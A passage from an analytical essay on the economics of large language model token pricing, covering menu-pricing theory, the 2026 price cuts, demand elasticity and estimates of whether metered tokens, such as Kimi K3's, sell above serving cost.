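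One of Meta's two prices is more than ten times the other, although the model is the same. Economists call this price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices for much the same product when differences in cost do not explain the gap. A seller would like to charge each buyer what the tokens are worth to that buyer, but it cannot observe this, so it can offer several options and let buyers sort themselves by the option they choose.

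Suppose, with invented numbers, that tokens cost the seller $1 per million and that there is one light buyer and one heavy buyer. The light buyer values *x* million tokens at 16√*x* dollars, and the heavy buyer at 20√*x*. The seller could offer them these plans:

| What the seller does | Light buyer | Heavy buyer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows who is who and charges each the full value | 64 million for $128 | 100 million for $200 | $164 |
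| Cannot tell them apart, keeps the same allowances | 64 million for $128 | 100 million for $168 | $132 |
| Cannot tell them apart, shrinks the small plan | 36 million for $96 | 100 million for $176 | $136 |
| Charges everyone $2 per million | 16 million for $32 | 25 million for $50 | $41 |

The heavy buyer values the small plan's 64 million tokens at $160 and would pay $128 for them, a gain of $32. The seller therefore has to leave the heavy buyer a gain of at least $32 on the large plan, so it can charge only $168. Shrinking the small plan loses $4 of profit on the light buyer, but it makes that plan less attractive to the heavy buyer, so the seller can charge $8 more for the large plan. A single metered price does much worse because it can't separate the buyers, and both buy too little.

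*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) solves a much more general version of this problem, in which users have many tasks, value accuracy differently on each, and can spend input and output tokens in any combination. The best menu is usually very hard to find when buyers differ in so many ways. But the paper shows that if the same technology turns tokens into value on every task, a single number for each user captures all the differences that matter to the seller.

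The seller can then use a standard formula for buyers who differ in only one respect. It gives a buyer with willingness to pay *w* the amount at which the cost of providing a little more equals

*w − (1 − F(w)) ÷ f(w)*

Here *F(w)* is the share of buyers who value the product at *w* or less, and *f(w)* is how densely buyers cluster around *w*. If values are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the formula becomes 2*w* − 100. The seller fully serves a buyer who values the product at 100, but treats one who values it at 75 as though they valued it at only 50. This keeps high-value buyers from choosing the cheaper option, as the shrunken plan does in the example.

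The 2025 version of the paper turns this solution into a menu of two-part tariffs, each a fixed fee plus a price per token, with higher markups for more intensive users. The March 2026 revision, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, describes it as a set of committed-spend contracts. The buyer pays for a budget and spends it on input and output tokens priced at their marginal cost. The seller makes its profit on the budget, so its markup doesn't distort the buyer's choice between input and output tokens. If an output token costs the seller three times as much as an input token, it also uses three times as much of the buyer's budget.

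Actual prices partly match this. Developers do sign contracts for committed spending and sell several models at different prices. But public price lists charge the same rate for every token, with no separate fee, and output consistently costs five times as much as input, which is unlikely to match the ratio of marginal costs. The 2025 economic model also assumes a single seller. Its revision adds competition from open-weight models, which limits what the leader can charge, and finds that sellers may use simple metered prices too. Three or four developers with similar AI models and nearly identical price lists have less freedom than the leader in the economic model, because buyers who dislike one developer's prices can switch to another.

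### Speed as a way to sort buyers

Bergemann and colleagues' buyers care how many tokens they get, and not how soon. McDougall and Sankaralingam, whose formula for the time a chip takes appeared earlier, build their theory of prices around waiting. A buyer's value from a task is

*w × x^α × y^β × (longest tolerable wait − actual wait)^γ*

where *x* and *y* are the input and output tokens, *α* and *β* set how much each matters, and *γ* measures impatience. In their simulations, *γ* runs from 0.10 to 0.45. If the time to spare before the deadline halves, the most patient buyer loses about 7% of the value and the least patient about 27%.

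The seller offers a cheaper tier on H100 chips, at $18.32 an hour for eight chips, and a faster tier on B200s, at $30.32. Impatient buyers choose the faster tier without the seller having to identify them, as long as upgrading improves the service more for them than for patient buyers. This condition held in 87 of the 105 cases McDougall and Sankaralingam tested.

In one set of cases, two tiers earned 26% more profit than the better single tier when buyers would wait up to 30 seconds, and 66% more when they would wait up to 100 seconds. With a 10-second limit, two tiers earned 20% less than the H100 alone. When buyers valued the service ten times as highly, two tiers earned less than the better single tier at most time limits, and never more than 1.5% extra, because the faster chip suited nearly everyone. Splitting the service by speed is therefore more profitable when the cost of the machines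 is a large share of what the answer is worth. The 26% and 66% gains are not forecasts for any particular developer.

The theory also implies that a customer with a thousand tasks should pay the same price per task as a customer with one, because serving a thousand costs a thousand times as much. This fits the public price lists but not the negotiated discounts. The model leaves out queues and capacity limits, which are why a developer would pay for predictable demand. It assumes that impatient buyers are no more willing to pay than patient ones, which seems doubtful because a trading firm that needs an answer in seconds probably also has more money at stake. It also assumes a single seller, although McDougall and Sankaralingam argue that competition would lower the prices without changing the structure of the menu.

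In both theories, the seller and buyer agree on a number of tokens. But when a model reasons before it answers, the developer's software largely decides how many tokens to generate, and the customer often cannot see them. *Who Pays for Thinking* (Feng, 2026) models what happens when the supplier that chooses the amount of reasoning also gains or loses from it. A supplier paid by the token may generate more reasoning than the answer is worth, while one paid a fixed price per answer may stop too early, because each further token reduces its margin.

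Feng measured the quality, delay and token use of five model deployments on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and compared metered with fixed prices for the three whose past prices were on record. Even when the average charge was the same, the two methods led suppliers to choose different amounts of reasoning and changed which services customers accepted. Society was better off under metered prices when the extra reasoning was worth more than it cost, and under fixed prices when it was not. The better method therefore depends on the task. Ten thousand more tokens may be worth buying to find a fault in a payment system but not to rename a file.

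## How fast are token prices falling, and why do bills still rise?

The November 2026 prices followed five months of cuts. In June, the 20-step agent task described earlier would have cost about $1.70 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In November it cost 55 cents on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. Yet American businesses spent more on AI in October than in any earlier month, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which uses payment data from the corporate card company Ramp.

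People who say that tokens are getting cheaper may mean any of three prices. The list price is what a developer charges for tokens from one model. The fixed-performance price is the lowest cost of getting work of a given quality, such as a certain score on a test, from any model. The average price is what customers spend divided by the number of tokens they use.

These prices can move in different directions. If a developer releases a cheap model that is as good as last year's best, the fixed-performance price falls even though no list price has changed. The average price falls if customers move their work to the cheap model, and rises if they move to an expensive new one.

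### List prices

Developers rarely change the price of a model they have already released. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found only one such change to a closed model in its data for April 2024 to November 2025. List prices fell mainly because developers released cheaper successors.

Du estimates the speed of this decline from 62 list prices between 2020 and early 2026. Input token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest group of models and every 1.55 years for the middle group. Flagship prices followed no clear trend, because developers charged far more for new models that reason before answering. The half-lives are rough because the fitted curves explain only 19% of the variation in the cheapest group and 31% in the middle one, and because GPT-4 appears both as a flagship and as the start of the middle group's price series.

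Prices fell much faster in 2026. The table combines the dated price history in Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, with the November prices given earlier. Prices are in dollars per million tokens of new input, cached input and output. The last column shows what the 20-step task would cost at those prices, assuming that storing text for reuse cost 25% extra throughout.

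| Model line | June or July 2026 | November 2026 | Cost of the 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | 1.00 / 0.10 / 6.00 | 0.10 / 0.01 / 0.50 | $0.34 → $0.03 |
| OpenAI Sol | 5.00 / 0.50 / 30.00 | 2.00 / 0.10 / 10.00 | $1.70 → $0.55 |
| Anthropic Opus | 5.00 / 0.50 / 25.00 | 4.00 / 0.20 / 20.00 | $1.60 → $1.09 |
| Anthropic Fable | 10.00 / 1.00 / 50.00 | 8.00 / 0.20 / 40.00 | $3.20 → $1.99 |

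On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Developers often wait months before cutting a model's price, but OpenAI cut these three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). On August 10, Anthropic made the introductory price of Claude Sonnet 5 permanent, and on August 21 OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Sol for three months. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half that temporary price, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with input and output prices 20% lower than Opus 5's.

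The next round of price cuts came after Google released Gemini 4 and sold its Argon model at half the list price. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each cut the price of their top model by 20% (Willison, 2026).

Some cuts affected only cached input. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but cut the price of cached input from $1 to 25 cents. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper for coding agents, because cached input accounts for 96% to 99% of the tokens they use. At the prices above, the cut saves 22% on the 20-step task and 52% on the 100-step version. Woolf's estimate therefore fits only very long sessions, in which cached input makes up nearly all of the bill as well as the tokens.

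### The price of a fixed level of performance

Gundlach and colleagues measured what it costs to run whole tests. They collected old price lists from the Internet Archive and multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (programming). The largest sample, for GPQA-Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted this equation:

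*log(price of running the test) = a + b × score + c × time*

The scale used for the score counts a rise from 90% to 95% as a bigger step than a rise from 50% to 55%. The number *c* measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score. On GPQA-Diamond, *c* implies that the price falls by a factor of 5.3 a year.

The main estimates include only models that beat every earlier one on either score or price, since a careful buyer would choose among these. The table gives the factor by which the price fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

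| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They separate the causes using open-weight models, which anyone can run. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of the machines, so a fall in price should reflect better technology more than shrinking profit margins. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. They attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithmic progress, meaning better model design, training and data. Prices fell faster for all models than for open-weight ones,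 by a factor of about 1.2 on the science test and 2.5 on the mathematics test, which gives a rough idea of how much competition added to the fall.

The estimate for algorithms depends on which models are in the sample. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than the hardware gain alone. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers build many models to be fast or good at other things, so those models' prices are a poor guide to the best available price. That is reasonable, but it means the factor of 3 describes the best models for these tests, not the typical model. The programming estimate rests on 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall.

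Prices also fall at different rates for different levels of performance. The price of performance in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest range. Customers with simple work may therefore see prices fall much more slowly than the headline rate.

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier estimated a much faster fall in prices, by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, but they measured the price per token, which overstates the saving when newer models use more tokens to reach the same score. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that published estimates of yearly efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

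Sellers' claims need similar care. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall. But OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%. A day earlier, the same task would have cost about 30% of what it did with the older models, a fall of just over threefold.

Any given score gets cheaper over time, but the best available score gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose by 3 to 18 times a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much as before. Developers set some records this way, using larger models and longer reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, scores among the best-value models improved only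 about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. The estimated range of 3 to 18 is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test, so the direction of the trend is much better established than its speed.

### The average price customers pay

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. A similar index from Silicon Data, a research firm, fell 54%, from $2.07 in late May to below $1 in October (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). The levels differ because Ramp counts only its own customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

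Customers pay far less on average than the list prices. In April 2026, businesses paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5, according to Ramp. Its list price was $5 for input and $30 for output, but most of the tokens were cached input, and large buyers had discounts.

The average price can therefore fall even when list prices stay the same. The 20-step task on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $1.09 for 1.07 million tokens, or $1.02 per million. The 100-step version costs $9.45 for 25.35 million tokens, or $0.37 per million. At the same rates, the longer task's average price is 63% lower, but its total bill is almost nine times as high. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that longer agent sessions were one reason for the decline.

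Customers can also lower the average price by switching to cheaper models. Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* suggested in June that this might explain part of the early fall in Silicon Data's index. Ramp's data seemed to support this in September, when the most expensive models' share of tokens had dropped to 45% from a peak of 53% in August. Some firms had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

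By December, Kharazian had put more weight on price cuts. Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, calculates that models costing more than $15 per million output tokens account for 25% of a firm's AI spending after the first month in which it spends $100, and 64% by its 21st month. This shows that firms tend to buy better models as they gain experience. Some firms could still have switched to cheaper models in the summer of 2026, because the calculation follows firms by how long they have used AI, not by date. It also measures spending, and an expensive model can account for most of the spending with less than half of the tokens.

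Both explanations are probably partly true. The list prices in the first table fell by at least 20% in every line, so Ramp's average would have dropped even if no customer had switched.

### Efficiency, competition and spare capacity

OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to greater efficiency. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs the model, which helped cut serving costs by 20%, and had run experiments that made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. If these gains are separate, together they reduce costs by about 30%. OpenAI would have needed an 80% reduction to cut Luna's price by 80% without losing margin. Other improvements, which OpenAI describes without figures, may account for some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a fivefold gain in efficiency within three weeks of launch.

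Normal technical progress is slower than that. *tokens too cheap to meter* (jyn, 2026) estimates that inference software improves by 10% to 50% a year and finds that the energy efficiency of chips doubles about every two years. Together these would at most roughly halve the cost of running the same model each year. A redesigned model can save more. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less compute than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this, which plausibly explains a 20% cut.

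Competition explains the size and timing of the cuts better. Woolf points out that, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, without the 80% cut. DeepSeek had been selling a smaller model, V4 Flash, since April for $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, compared with Luna's original $1 and $6. OpenAI and Anthropic also answered each other's cuts, sometimes on the same day. Programmers can switch models by changing a setting.

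A rival can have this effect without winning many customers. Kharazian puts open-weight models at only about 1% of business AI spending on Ramp, not counting firms that run the models themselves, but argues that they limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Du gives an earlier example from January 2025, when DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its R1 reasoning model and OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that reasoning was expensive because of market power, not cost. That follows only if R1 cost about as much to run as o1 and DeepSeek was not selling it at a loss.

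A third possibility is that developers cut prices to fill idle machines, on which extra tokens cost them little. But if the industry had too many machines, rents for them should have fallen too. Instead, rents rose during 2026 while token prices dropped (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). One developer could still have had idle machines under a long contract, but with rents rising, it might have done better to rent them to someone else.

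Developers have spare capacity at regular times. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) finds that business use of tokens follows office hours and drops sharply at weekends. Sunday accounted for 6.3% of weekly use in the third quarter of 2026, less than half of an even daily share. This gives developers a reason to discount work that can wait, as they do with batch processing, but not to cut the price of requests made during office hours.

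### How much more do customers buy when prices fall?

Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a customer buys 100 million tokens at $1 per million. If the elasticity is 1.1 and the price drops to 99 cents, the customer buys 101.1 million tokens and spends $100.09, so the seller's revenue barely changes.

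For larger price cuts, if the elasticity stays constant, spending changes by the factor

*(new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)*

If the price halves, the results are:

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 29% lower |
| 1.0 | 2 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 2.14 times as many | 7% higher |
| 2.0 | 4 times as many | 2 times as high |

At an elasticity of 1.1, the 41% fall in Ramp's average price would raise spending by about 5%, and an 80% price cut would raise it by 17%.

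People who expect cheap tokens to increase spending often cite the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient use of coal would increase the total amount burned. For tokens, the equivalent claim is that cheaper inference increases total compute use, which requires an elasticity above one. Token use rises as prices fall at any elasticity above zero, so that rise alone does not establish the claim.

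Most estimates of the price elasticity of demand for tokens are close to one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above one, and *Tokens Aren't Fungible* (whoisnnamdi) finds almost exactly one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, but that figure comes from comparing different models. Expensive models are often better, and their quality attracts buyers who would otherwise be put off by the price, so the comparison understates how much buyers respond when one model gets cheaper.

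When a seller cuts its price, its usage can grow far more than the whole market's, because it takes customers from rivals. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8 times during OpenAI's summer discounts, and use of Terra 5.6 times. Use of Sol, which stayed at list price, rose only 1.1 times, so interest in a new family of models explains little of the jump. Most of the share OpenAI gained came from other developers. If those developers match the discount, as they did in 2026, much of the gain may disappear while the lower price remains.

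Ramp's autumn figures roughly fit an elasticity of one. The average price fell 21% in the month to early November, while token spending in October rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, so token use must have risen by almost 30%. But this does not show how customers respond to price, because some would have used more tokens anyway. Longer agent sessions also both raise the number of tokens and lower the average price, even if no one has noticed a price cut.

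These estimates also cover short periods. A company may need a year to build a product that only makes sense with cheap tokens, so the long-run elasticity could be higher.

### Why bills rise anyway

Demand also grows for reasons other than price. Businesses on Ramp spent four times as much on AI in February 2026 as a year earlier (Ramp, 2026). Growth then slowed sharply, with token spending flat in August and September, total AI spending up 1.65% in October, and token spending up 0.6% in November. Spending grew for longer on Vercel, a platform for software developers, where the cost per token had fallen by October to 43% of its April level.

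Bills still rise partly because tasks are getting longer. Suppose a programmer pays $1.60 in July for Claude Opus 5 to do a 20-step task, and $9.45 in November for Opus 5.5 to do a 100-step task. By November the original task would cost 32% less, but the programmer's bill is almost six times as high.

The Next Web reported in June that companies' AI bills had tripled despite a 98% drop in token prices, because agents use 18.6 times as many tokens per developer. That increase alone does not explain the higher bills. At 2% of the old price, a tripled bill means 150 times as many tokens, so the number of people using agents would also have had to grow about eightfold.

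Reasoning has a similar effect within a single request. In the earlier Gemini example, 10,000 reasoning tokens raised the cost of an answer from 0.9 cents to about 11 cents. Even a 90% price cut would not quite offset that. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 model at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

Customers also move to better models. A firm that ran the 20-step task on GPT-5.6 Luna in June paid 34 cents. If it now switches to Claude Fable 5.2 for a more reliable result, it pays $1.99, even though both developers have cut their prices since June. Models in the top price range, such as Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, accounted for 69.5% of the token spending that Ramp tracked in October, up from 67.7% in September.

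A small number of firms account for most of the growth. In October, the top 1% of firms on Ramp spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32. These top firms supply about 80% of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so total spending depends largely on them. Spending by this small group also varies from month to month. It fell 9.7% per employee in August, when many engineers take holidays, rose 9% in October and fell again in November.

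Spending grows more slowly as firms gain experience with AI. According to Kharazian, a typical firm increases its spending by 23.6% a month in its first year and by 6.8% a month by month 18. The bill still doubles in under a year at that rate, but these averages come partly from a period when prices were falling more slowly. Kharazian told Phillips that by November the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most, because a fairly cheap model could now do much of their work.

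Newer customers may not make up the difference. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, but they spent less than at their summer peak. Customer service teams' share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and Kharazian expects much of their work to go to cheaper, faster models.

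## Are metered tokens sold below cost?

The price cuts of 2026 strengthened an old suspicion that developers sell tokens at a loss, cover the loss with investors' money, and will raise prices once customers depend on them. Whether tokens are sold at a loss depends partly on which costs the price should cover.

The server described earlier costs $24 an hour and can produce 72 million tokens in that time. Suppose its operator charges $1 per million tokens, spent $100 million training the model, and will sell 100 trillion tokens before replacing the model.

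| Costs counted | Cost per million tokens | Result at a price of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, with the server always full | $0.33 | gain of $0.67 |
| Serving, with the server 60% idle | $0.83 | gain of $0.17 |
| Serving, idle time and training | $1.83 | loss of $0.83 |

The same price is profitable by the first two counts and subsidised by the last. The difference matters if investors stop paying. A seller that charged 20 cents would lose money on every token, so its losses would grow with sales until it raised the price or closed. A seller that charged 50 cents could become profitable by selling more tokens in its quiet hours. A seller that charged $1 could keep selling its existing model indefinitely, because the training is already paid for, but its sales would not cover the cost of training the next one. Goedecke similarly argues in *AI inference is obviously profitable* that if OpenAI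 and Anthropic failed, whoever acquired their models could keep selling tokens at a profit.

### The argument from open-weight models

Outsiders do not know what OpenAI or Anthropic pay to serve a model, or how large the model is, but they know much more about open-weight models. An inference provider that downloads an open-weight model has no training cost to recover, and if it charges much more than its costs, a rival can undercut it with the same model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) therefore uses these providers' prices to estimate the marginal cost of inference. In its OpenRouter data, prices for closed models are about six times those for open models on average.

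Competition can leave the price above the cheapest provider's cost. If two providers offer equally good answers, and a token costs one of them 1 cent to produce and the other 4 cents, the cheaper provider can win the customer by charging slightly less than 4 cents. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) describes an auction that works this way and tests it with Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and general questions. The winning price ranged from close to the winner's cost to far above it, depending on the task and the quality required.

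The gap should be smaller when providers run the same model, since they can buy the same chips and use the same free software. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts the advantage of custom software at about 10% for unmodified models. Competition should then keep prices slightly above the cost of serving, unless providers sell at a loss.

### What it costs to serve Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. In November, the software developer Hadley Wickham, who uses the model for programming and rates it slightly below Claude Opus 5.5, compared its price with the cost of running it. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, lists 21 providers on OpenRouter, including these (prices in dollars per million tokens):

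| Provider | New input | Cached input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | 0.28 | 0.13 | 9.60 | 0.59 |
| Fireworks | 2.10 | 0.21 | 10.50 | 0.79 |
| DigitalOcean | 2.55 | 0.26 | 12.95 | 0.97 |
| Moonshot AI, Amazon, Together and three others | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 | 1.13 |
| Alibaba | 3.45 | 0.34 | 17.25 | 1.30 |

The blended price assumes 20 input tokens for each output token, with 95% of the input cached.

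Wickham prices an eight-chip Nvidia server at $550,000. A three-year loan at 8% interest comes to about $17,000 a month. Space in a data centre, bandwidth, electricity and smaller items bring the total to about $23,000, roughly the same as renting eight chips at $4 an hour each. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured 6,083 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens a second. Eight chips at about that speed could process 124 billion tokens a month. At 75% utilisation they process 93 billion, at a cost of $0.25 per million. The most common price, $1.13 per million, is 4.5 times that cost.

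That ratio is probably too high, because the price and the speed are based on different mixes of tokens. SemiAnalysis replays coding sessions and counts every token, including cached input, which needs little processing. Its *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* reports about ten simultaneous users, each getting 53 output tokens a second, or 530 in all. If they share one eight-chip server, only about one token in 90 is output, compared with one in 21 in Wickham's blend.

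Providers earn less per million tokens from such sessions because so much of the text is cached input, which is cheap. With 100 input tokens for each output token and 98% of the input cached, Moonshot's price averages $0.50 per million tokens and Wafer's $0.23. At that mix, the most common price is about twice Wickham's estimate of the cost, and the cheapest providers roughly break even.

Measurements without caching give a similar ratio of price to cost. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the inference provider Umans reports a test using requests with 8,192 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. One eight-chip B300 server produced 552 output tokens a second while handling 16 requests at once. With Wickham's monthly cost and utilisation, that comes to $2.33 per million tokens, counting input and output. Moonshot charges $4.31 per million for the same mix.

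### What could make the estimate wrong

Wickham calls 75% utilisation reasonable but gives no evidence. In both of the recalculated cases, the server would break even at about 40%, the same utilisation as in the earlier example of a company that rents enough machines for its busiest hour. A provider with few customers would do far worse. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* found in its tests that tokens cost 17.5 times as much at one request a second as at full load. Doubleword, another inference provider, sells K3 at half price to customers who will wait overnight, so a good part of the live price may pay for Doubleword's spare capacity.

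Faster answers also cost more to serve. SemiAnalysis finds that K3 costs about three times as much at 150 tokens a second as at 50. Wickham also leaves out staff costs, but his machine costs may be high. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a B300 chip at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, depending on the supplier. At those rates and 75% utilisation, his estimated cost falls to between 14 and 18 cents.

The providers could all be selling at a loss. Wickham suspects that some of the cheapest are spending investors' money to attract customers. This is less likely at $1.13, because Amazon doesn't depend on venture capital. Umans, which describes itself as self-funded, charges the same as Moonshot for output ($15) and cached input (30 cents).

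Oddly, though, six sellers with different costs charge exactly the same price. Willison (2026) noticed the same pattern among the first providers in July. The model's licence may help explain this. Moonshot AI requires any company that sells access to K3 and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement. Almost all cloud platforms exceed that threshold, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3 revenue, according to China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). A provider that gave up 30% of 50 cents would keep 35 cents, which still covers Wickham's 25 cents. Part of K3's price may therefore go towards Moonshot's training, so the price does not reflect serving cost alone.

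### Closed models at the same cost

Activant Capital reports that K3 scored 93.5% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, against 94.6% for the best closed model, although the test no longer separates good models well at scores this high. The table shows the list prices given earlier, weighted by the mix of tokens in long coding sessions and divided by Wickham's 25 cents.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Multiple of K3's estimated cost |
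|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | $0.88 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.94 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.75 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K3 from Moonshot | $0.50 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.47 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.24 | 1.0 |

If Opus 5.5 costs Anthropic as much to serve as Wickham estimates K3 costs, its price is almost twice its serving cost. The comparison would fail if Opus were much more expensive to run than K3. K3 is a very large model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of which are used for each token. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models.

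GPT-6.2 Sol would only break even, though OpenAI may still make money on it because the model may be smaller or the machines cheaper. At $3 per chip-hour, K3 would cost 18 cents to serve. If Sol cost the same, OpenAI's margin would be a little over 20%.

Before the price cuts, open-weight prices were stronger evidence that metered tokens were not sold below cost. DSHR's Blog (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. A million new input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $35 from OpenAI and $5.22 from DeepSeek ($1.74 for input and $3.48 for output). If DeepSeek covered its own costs, GPT-5.5 would have had to cost almost seven times as much to run as V4 Pro for OpenAI to lose money at list price. In November, Opus 5.5 cost about as much as K3, and Sol about half as much.

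### The case that prices are too low

David Rosenthal, who writes DSHR's Blog, argues in *AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026) that AI companies copied drug dealers by giving away the first dose. He cites a test in which SemiAnalysis ran coding tasks on $200 monthly plans until they reached their limits. The plans yielded tokens worth $8,000 at Anthropic's metered prices and $14,000 at OpenAI's. Rosenthal calculates subsidies of up to 40 and 70 times, but notes that this assumes the metered price is not itself subsidised. The test compares flat-rate plans with metered prices, so it cannot show whether metered prices cover the cost.

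Zitron's *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* makes the wider claim that every AI service sells computing below cost. His evidence also comes from flat-rate plans. Microsoft lost more than $20 a month on the average user of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, in early 2023, and in June 2026 it began charging by the token. Zitron calls metered charges the "actual costs", and so concedes that metered prices are not below cost. Charging by the token would not have stopped Microsoft's losses if those charges were also far below cost.

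Rosenthal does question metered prices directly. He calls it implausible that tokens sell for four times what they cost, as SemiAnalysis assumed. The K3 estimate suggests that SemiAnalysis's assumption was fair in June, when Rosenthal was writing, because GPT-5.6 Sol then sold for 3.6 times K3's estimated serving cost. But four times cost is too high for most of the models in the November price lists.

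An earlier article, *The Unsustainable Economics of LLM APIs*, puts the subsidy on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at about 90% of its cost. The model sold for $0.60 per million output tokens, which implies a cost of about $6. Erdil estimates a cost of $1.31 for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, running on H100 chips. A cost of $6 is plausible if a machine serves one user at a time, but OpenAI has more than enough customers to fill its batches.

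In his reply, Goedecke assumes that four older chips, A100s, running a 70-billion-parameter model produce 2 million output tokens an hour. Power and cooling cost 26 cents an hour, and the chips, at $20,000 each spread over five years, cost another $1.80. The total is about $1 per million tokens, while OpenAI charged $4.50 for GPT-5.4-mini. His estimate leaves out the rest of the server, interest and staff, and assumes that the machines run at full load. At 40% utilisation the cost would be about $2.60, still well below the price. He adds that developers need the difference to pay for training.

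Company accounts also suggest that metered tokens are not sold below cost. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from metered use, so it could hardly have earned the 85% margin cited in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* if it sold those tokens below serving cost.

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues more narrowly that the lowest prices in the summer 2026 price war were below serving cost and that private lenders funded the gap, while OpenAI and Anthropic defended more expensive tiers. Fortune (2026) also reports a fierce price war among Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. Wafer's price for K3 leaves little or no margin in long coding sessions, so some of the lowest-priced sellers could well be losing money.

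### The subsidies that remain possible

OpenAI and Anthropic are very unlikely to be selling their larger models below serving cost at list price, even allowing for a good deal of idle time. The evidence is weaker for mid-range models since the autumn price cuts, and weaker still for customers with discounts. If large buyers get 30% to 40% off, as Addepto estimates, GPT-6.2 Sol's price in long coding sessions falls to between 14 and 17 cents, which covers K3's cost only at the lowest rents.

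Some metered prices are probably below serving cost by design. At Meta's "contributor" rates, the same sessions cost customers about 0.6 cents per million tokens. SemiAnalysis estimated that serving DeepSeek V4 Pro costs 0.9 cents per million on one of Nvidia's most efficient systems. Unless Muse Spark is much cheaper to run, Meta loses money on these tokens in exchange for the customers' data.

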